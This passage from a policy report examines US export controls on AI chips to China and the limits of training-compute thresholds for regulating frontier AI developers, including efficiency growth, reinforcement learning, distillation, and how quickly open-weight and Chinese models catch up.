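However, TPP does not count memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. To answer questions with a model, a chip has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory, so a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory can still serve users well. The H20 was therefore still quite good for inference, although the 2023 limits made it a poor chip for training.

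In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 would need a licence after all, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2022 rule had given the government the power to send such letters about any product, whatever its score. In August the government reversed course again and announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell chips in China if they gave it 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

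Designing chips to fit a threshold works only while buyers want them, and by then Chinese demand had become a problem. In December 2025 Senator Mike Rounds said that Nvidia was not selling chips in China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China would not accept degraded chips.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In its last week, the Biden administration also tried to control where AI chips went in the rest of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025. It introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and new controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

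The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could import chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained cut off. Every other country, including India, Switzerland and Singapore, faced a total cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, although companies with approved data centres could exceed it.

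**790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 50,000 H100s**

TPP was first used to decide which chips needed a licence, and here it was used to set a quota for whole countries. The quota would have limited how many countries could compete at the frontier, but it was not very tight by the standards of the time. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months.

Nobody ever had to comply with most of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security had given exporters 120 days to comply. In May 2025, before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. The older restrictions on China stayed in place.

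### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. AMD could sell a comparable chip, the MI325X. The government would take a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. A company still needs a licence to sell China a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. But if the TPP is below 21,000 and the memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials now decide each application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse. The seller must also meet several conditions:

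- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Total shipments of that chip to China are no more than half of its shipments to US customers.
- The exports will not delay any American order.
- An independent US laboratory has tested the chips.
- The buyer screens its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

The new ceiling is 4.4 times the 2022 threshold, which works out to growth of about 57% a year over the three and a quarter years between the two rules. The MTOPS thresholds grew 73% a year from 1996 to 2002. This comparison slightly understates the difference, because a purchase below one of the old thresholds usually needed no licence, while one below 21,000 still needs an official's approval.

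Officials seem to have chosen which chips to allow before they set the 2026 ceiling. Introl puts the MI325X at a TPP of 20,800, only 1% under the limit. Nvidia's more advanced B200, at about 36,000, is well above it. In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, Nvidia had adjusted its chips to fit the government's thresholds.

The reasons differed from those of the 1990s, when officials raised the thresholds mainly because ordinary businesses were buying faster computers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. Foreign supply also seems to have played a part. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reports that the White House had relied on an analysis in which Huawei would make several million of its 910C chips in 2026,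 far more than industry experts forecast. If the experts were right, the government greatly overestimated Huawei's supply when it relaxed its rule.

The cap of half of US sales is generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ask to send 500,000 to China. One developer with all of them could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under six days.

At first it was not clear that China would buy the H200. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said China was rejecting the chip. But ByteDance and Alibaba had reportedly asked for permission to buy it, so the Chinese government and Chinese developers apparently disagreed.

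### How many chips reach China anyway

Diversion does not change the written threshold, but it lets some buyers get chips the rule was supposed to deny them. The scale of diversion is uncertain. The highest-level official confirmation from the industry came on 3 December 2026, when Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

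Huang said that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology and placed the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. The Commerce Department had opened its own investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*

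The testimony established that smuggling happens but gave no total. The earlier estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 is about 70% of the number the same organisation thought Huawei could make in a year. A single criminal case also suggests a large trade. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites unproven charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people over $2.5 billion worth of servers. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that is at most about 80,000 chips, and probably fewer because servers contain other expensive parts.

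Legal sales may have supplied China with more chips than smuggling did, although weaker ones. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren claimed that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, including some to military companies. She did not specify the period or the models.

Old chips also stay useful after a rule changes. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*, CNBC found that a Chinese satellite company had trained an image-analysis model on 16 A800s, a chip Nvidia says it has not sold since 2023. Nobody has established when the company bought the chips, and it may have done so legally.

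Chinese developers can also rent restricted chips abroad. Anthropic's paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres. This relied on a gap in the rules rather than on smuggling, because US law covered the sale of the chips but not their remote use.

Congress may tighten the rules through two bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would add controls on chip exports. Both had bipartisan support in December 2026 but had not passed. Nvidia has promised tracking software, a new compliance chief and a board committee on export controls, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

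### Do the controls work?

James Lewis, a technology-policy analyst who has long written about export controls, thinks they do more harm than good. *H200* describes earlier cases in which American restrictions hurt American companies and helped their competitors. For instance, European companies developed their own satellite components after the US blocked satellite exports, and Turkey built up a drone industry when the US refused to sell it drones. Lewis considers the MTOPS thresholds the closest precedent, and argues that they were easy to get around and encouraged China to build its own chip industry. Lewis accepts that controls can make a rival's products more expensive and less capable, but doesn't think the effect is large enough to justify the damage.

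Anthropic takes the opposite view. Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before a Senate subcommittee, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, that China has enough energy and talent and lags meaningfully only in computing power, and argued against selling the H200. The company's 2026 paper adds that executives at leading Chinese developers name the shortage of computing power as a main constraint and blame export controls for it.

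Both sides of this argument have commercial interests. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Nvidia, which agrees with Lewis that restrictions have not slowed China, wants to sell chips to those developers.

Lewis's prediction that China would replace American chips has not come true so far. An analysis that Anthropic cites projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much total TPP as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On these projections Huawei is not catching up, though its output could still grow if Nvidia's more than doubles. Controls on chipmaking machines probably explain much of Huawei's lag, so the chip thresholds are only part of the reason.

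It is much more certain that the United States is ahead of China than how far ahead it is. Chhabra testified that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them, which together imply a 400-fold difference in output. Huawei's 4% implies a 25-fold difference from Nvidia alone. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. These figures measure different things, but a government choosing a threshold would need to know which to rely on.

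Lewis has a better case on the results. Anthropic itself estimates that American models are "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. If the aim was to keep China far from the frontier, four years of controls have not achieved it. Anthropic attributes China's success to smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is plausible, and reports that DeepSeek trained on banned American chips support it, because a developer with enough good Chinese chips would have little reason to obtain banned ones. But the same explanation could account for almost any Chinese success, so it is hard to test unless governments close those routes and see whether the gap widens.

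The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without keeping its leading developers far behind. No one knows how much further ahead those developers would be with unlimited chips. The H200 decision makes this harder to judge, since any Chinese progress from 2026 onwards could come from chips that the United States chose to sell.

### Designing around a number

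Selling a chip just below a threshold obeys the rule. Whether it defeats the rule's purpose depends on what the company had to give up. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached two limits at once, so Nvidia could choose which one to miss. It cut bandwidth, which its customers could more easily do without. Under the 2023 rule, reaching any one of several limits was enough, so Nvidia had to reduce the H20's processing speed to 15% of the H100's, a substantial loss for anyone training a model. Both rules used the same 4,800 threshold, but the second was much stronger because of how it combined the limits.

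The January 2026 conditions go further to prevent redesign. A chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a new chip that Nvidia designs for China does not qualify. Exports are also capped at half of US sales, so even without the first condition, a chip with no US buyers would have an export cap of zero. Careful drafting can stop a company from designing around a threshold, but the government can still choose to allow faster chips, and the same rule allows sales of one nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

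An AI developer can work around a training-compute threshold more easily than Nvidia can work around TPP, because it does not have to manufacture anything. It can stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by planning a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵. An agreement could make this less attractive by covering any developer that exceeds a threshold on at least one of several measures, such as its largest training run, its total computing power or its research budget. It could also let someone add a developer that stays below all the thresholds, as the European Commission can with individual models and as the US government did with the H20. In an agreement among competitors, whoever had that power would decide which company has to slow down. The H20 went from banned to permitted in four months, which suggests that the companies would lobby hard.

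## Why can the most capable models fall below a training-compute threshold?

A developer can stay below a training-compute threshold without trying to. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed the most to recent growth in capabilities.

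A rule that applied only to individual models above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models, but a rule that applied to developers would still cover Anthropic if at least one of its models was above the threshold.

The effect on the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is less clear. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that many of the models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but Kaplan did not give a figure for each. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be above the EU's threshold, while one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ would be below it. Forecasts that rely on public estimates also look less reliable now, and Kumar and Manning's median of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 may be too high.

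GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from the summer of 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run of that size would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the start of the year, and it also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI had also found ways to improve its models with less compute. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute again, so they saw GPT-5 as a pause in the growth.

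### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It rises as researchers find better training methods and data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date.

Suppose efficiency grows g-fold each year and a government sets a threshold of T. After t years, a developer just below the threshold can reach this much effective compute:

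**Effective compute = T × gᵗ**

To keep covering models of the same capability, the government would have to lower the threshold:

**New threshold = T ÷ gᵗ**

The table applies both formulas to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It uses g = 3, the rate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites for its treaty, and g = 6, a more recent estimate.

| Years | Effective compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, g = 3 | Effective compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, g = 6 | New threshold, g = 3 | New threshold, g = 6 |
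|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the faster rate, the threshold has to fall tenfold about every 15 months. At the slower rate it takes about 25 months.

For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, every figure is one tenth as large, so after three years at the faster rate the new threshold would be 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. The sixteen H100s that the institute's draft treaty would leave unmonitored could perform that much computation in about five weeks, under the draft's assumptions.

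The US executive order set its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, a little over three years before Kaplan's disclosure. Over that time, efficiency would have grown about 30-fold at the slower rate and about 260-fold at the faster one. At those rates, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP with 2023 methods using between 4 × 10²³ and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 used slightly more than the upper figure in total.

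This arithmetic matters most for a rule that aims to prevent a fixed harm. If the aim is to slow the leading developers, efficiency gains that everyone shares do not change which developers lead. But a developer with better methods than the others can rival the leaders while staying below the threshold. In the earlier example of ten invented developers, A used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its largest run and E used 8 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold of 10²⁶. If E's methods are a year ahead of A's and g is 6, E's run is equivalent to 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with A's methods, almost as much as A used.

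### How fast is efficiency growing?

The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The difficulty is that developers usually add compute and improve their methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues separated them with a simple model:

**Capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b**

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. The estimate took three steps:

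1. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to connect them.
2. They estimated k from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each of these families contains models of several sizes that Meta trained with the same methods and data, so differences within a family should come from compute. The average k was 0.168.
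3. They subtracted the contribution of compute from the capability of each frontier model. The remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year.

**g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6**

The estimate of g depends heavily on k, which is based on only three model families. The original Llama models give a g of about 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues put the overall range at 1 to 50. If g is 1, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would never need to change, but if g is 50, it would have to fall to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP within a year.

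Their second estimate, which follows the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, was about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. This may be the better figure for someone worried about missing a developer, because the developer with the most efficient methods is the most likely to be missed.

The model uses the same rate of efficiency growth for small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption, and they suggest that progress could be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. The third year in the table is less certain than the first because it applies the same rate across a more than 200-fold drop in compute.

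Kaplan's disclosure creates another problem for these estimates. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, the estimate of g does not change, because it depends only on growth. But if they overestimate recent models more than old ones, they attribute too much progress to compute and too little to algorithms. If the overestimate doubles over a year, the true g is twice the estimate, or 12 instead of 6.

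Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up since the period Ho and colleagues studied. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

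METR measured capability rather than efficiency, so its estimate does not give a new value for g. But if algorithmic progress alone had doubled in speed, a threshold would need to fall as far in one year as the table shows for two.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's models began improving faster by a similar amount in late 2025, and Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later. If so, each company has had one speed-up, which gives us less reason to expect g to keep rising. The dates fit this explanation quite well, but they do not rule out METR's.

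### Why a thirteenfold fall in cost is something else

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price users pay to run a model that reaches a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Using 13 as g would be a mistake, because g is about the compute a developer needs to train a model.

The price of using a model can fall for reasons unrelated to training compute, such as cheaper chips, more efficient software, or a company accepting a smaller profit. The price can even fall while training compute rises. If a developer trains a small model on far more data than is usual for its size, the extra training compute brings the model closer to the threshold, but its small size keeps it cheap to run.

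### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reported this loss for 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's own codebase. Perplexity is another form of the same measure.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss data for METR, with the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a rate four to ten times as fast, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

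OpenAI reports that its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and it expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate, but less than five months at the new rate.

The sudden acceleration is surprising because scaling laws normally predict a slowdown. With unchanged methods, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. The acceleration means that OpenAI's effective compute grew much faster than before, but we cannot tell from the loss alone whether the company used more chips or better methods. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

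If OpenAI lowered its loss mainly by using more compute, its new models are more likely to be above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the threshold works as intended. If it did so mainly by improving its methods, the threshold is going out of date faster than the table suggests. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, although less clearly than OpenAI's. Most of Anthropic's models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, so better methods were probably a large part of the reason.

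The acceleration may not be entirely real. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve results from how the company measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small test set. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the published figures may not correct for that.

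### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, yet the models became far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from work done after pretraining.

Much of it came from reinforcement learning. The developer gives a pretrained model many tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and lets it try each one several times. A program or another model scores the attempts. The developer adjusts the pretrained model's parameters to make it more likely to repeat what worked.

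Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. These are the figures for OpenAI's models, as IT之家 reports them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

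The reasoning models o1 and o3 start from about the same loss as GPT-4o but score 15 to 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than all three, yet it scores below o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet follow the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores rising from 130 to 133 to 140 and almost no change in loss.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, reinforcement learning has made models much better at some kinds of work but helped less with others.

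Reinforcement learning is not free, because the model has to generate all those attempts. A common approximation for the compute this takes is:

**Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens**

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes a billion attempts during reinforcement learning, each 10,000 tokens long. Generating them takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on them adds to that. Pretraining the model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With five times as many attempts, reinforcement learning would take more compute than pretraining.

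If developers keep expanding reinforcement learning, a rule that counts only pretraining compute would miss more of the most capable models every year. Counting all the reinforcement learning compute as well may bring some of them back above the threshold.

### Training on other models' outputs

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, gives a new model some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Companies distill their own large models to make cheaper versions, and they sometimes distill a rival's model.

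When a small model is trained on text written by a larger one, its FLOP count leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it to write a trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model. If the large model has 100 billion active parameters, writing the text takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.2% of the compute used to train it. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but adding this amount would seldom push the smaller model over a threshold. Counting the large model's training as well would be more accurate but hard to do fairly, since one large model can help to train dozens of smaller ones.

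Ho and colleagues therefore left such models out of their estimate of g. Their sixfold figure applies to developers who do their own training from the start, so it probably understates how quickly the compute needed by other developers is falling.

A threshold on developers solves most of the problem when the large and small models belong to the same company. But if the small model belongs to a different company, that company may never train a model above the threshold. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that, besides using the leaders' outputs, a following developer can adopt efficiency gains the leaders have already proved and get more from the same chips.

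### Letting a model work longer

A finished model can often solve a harder problem if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning, tries several approaches or checks its work. These steps use extra compute when the model is run, which a training-compute threshold doesn't include.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that if developers get more of their improvements from inference after release, a model trained below a threshold can perform as well as one trained above it. A regulator would then have defined the group around the wrong models. Ord was less sure what would happen if developers mainly used the extra inference during training, as in reinforcement learning. That could speed up progress further, but a broad definition of training compute could still include the compute used for that inference.

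The same model can use very different amounts of compute when it runs. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce a 1,000-token answer, and a thousand times as much if it works on a problem for a million tokens. Its training compute is the same in both cases, and nobody knows during training how long users will let it run. Better software around the model could also make longer runs more productive, months after a regulator decided that the model was below the threshold.

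Models seem to differ in how well they use the extra time. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026, but the capability indices show no matching change in trend. Three METR researchers have suggested a tentative explanation. As Techkoll describes it, some models improve mainly by predicting text better and others by making better use of additional output, and both raise scores on benchmarks that allow long answers. If this is right, two models with the same training compute and even the same loss could differ considerably in what they can do in a day of work.

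The usual reply to Ord is that heavy inference needs chips too. Assuming 40% utilisation, answering a billion questions a day would take about 5,800 H100s at 1,000 tokens per answer, and 5.8 million at a million tokens per answer. The larger figure is more than three times the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A small company could not offer that service, however capable its model was. Inference already takes a large share of the leading developers' chips. Transformer cites an estimate that it accounts for 44% of OpenAI's compute.

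This reply is good if the concern is a company that runs an enormous number of AI workers, such as one that automates its own research, but much weaker if a few answers could do the damage. On the same assumptions, sixteen H100s could work through almost 2,800 problems a day at a million tokens each. The real number would be lower, because chips generating text usually run well below 40% utilisation, but even a few hundred could be plenty for someone looking for a way into a computer network.

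Compute also limits research. Developers find better methods by running experiments, and methods that look promising in a small model often need testing in a larger one. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though most of Anthropic's models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic was using a million or more H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, a million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, so the size of Anthropic's largest run is a poor indication of its total compute use.

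A developer's total compute may therefore identify it as a leader even when each of its training runs falls below the threshold. But total compute works best as a measure for developers who discover new methods, because once a method is public, others can use it without repeating the experiments that led to it.

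## How quickly do developers outside the group catch up?

In most tests from the second half of 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. Many developers have caught up to a level of capability that the leader reached some time ago, but very few have caught up to the leader's current level.

People often confuse reaching a level the leaders held earlier with closing the gap to them. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep describing China as "catching up" although evaluations have consistently put its models behind American ones. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer that always reaches the leaders' winter level by the following summer keeps improving without narrowing the gap.

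### A fixed level and a moving frontier

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in August 2025, the highest score at the time. According to Epoch AI's data, nine other developers had reached 150 by mid-August 2026.

| Developer | First model to score at least 150 | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 6 |
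| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.7 Max | 9 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 11 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 12 |

The scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction, so the exact order is unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.03 points below 150 in November 2025.

A group of all developers at GPT-5's level would have grown from one member to ten in a year. A group of developers with a model within 7 points of the record would have grown from five members in August 2025 to six a year later, although Meta and DeepSeek missed the cutoff by just 0.3 points. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set a new record from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to August 2026.

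Some dangers depend on whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, on a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break through a small, weakly defended network by itself. It was still far behind the best American models, which completed 28.5 steps on average, compared with Kimi K3's 17. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, those models took full control of the target about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did.

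Models behind the frontier can still endanger badly defended networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was months behind in hacking ability, but in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that it had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### Measured lags in late 2026

The catch-up lag is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and another developer reaching it. The most recent estimate for hacking is in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

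Z.ai's own results looked better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws. Developers can choose which results to advertise, so Epoch's broader measure is probably the better guide.

Three months earlier, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a lag of four to seven months. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them carry out longer attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten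 months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing.

Lags in general capability are similar. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2 as roughly equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In April, it had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September, using METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. It also estimated that this task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, which seems unlikely. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief called the report partly advocacy.

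Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. It counted the open model as level if it won in as few as 5% of recalculations from resampled data, which gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

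The average gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. This agrees better with the stricter rule than with the headline figure of four months.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, and it is shortest on the day an open model comes out. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who tracks open-weight models, measures it at release and usually finds two to six months. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a version of Claude that was 64 days old. By 3 December 2026 that lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

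Public benchmarks probably make the gap look too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, which no outside comparison includes. Other errors make the gap look too large, since a tester may run an open model through a hosting company that serves it badly, or make little effort to get the best out of it. On balance, six months seems a better guess than four.

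### Chinese and American developers

Comparing Chinese developers with American ones gives nearly the same answer, because almost all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But in August 2026, the Chinese developers were behind OpenAI and Anthropic rather than American developers in general. Kimi K3 had a slightly higher ECI score than the best models from Google, xAI and Meta, though the differences were within the margin of error.

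Reports from the autumn disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had shrunk to 3%, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark. In November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores relative to the American ones. A percentage gap on a test does not measure a lag in time, and models that score almost the same on one test can be far apart on a harder one.

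Tom's Hardware forecasts that the Chinese lag will grow to as much as nine months. The United States has restricted Chinese companies' rental of chips in Asian data centres, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result. American developers have also made their models harder to copy. Measurements so far do not show a nine-month lag.

### Models that run on one machine

The best open-weight models are too large for almost everyone who downloads them to run. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it uses at least 64 AI chips. The sixteen H100s that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave unmonitored have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, too little to hold the model. A threshold on chips can therefore restrict who runs a large open-weight model even after its developer has published it.

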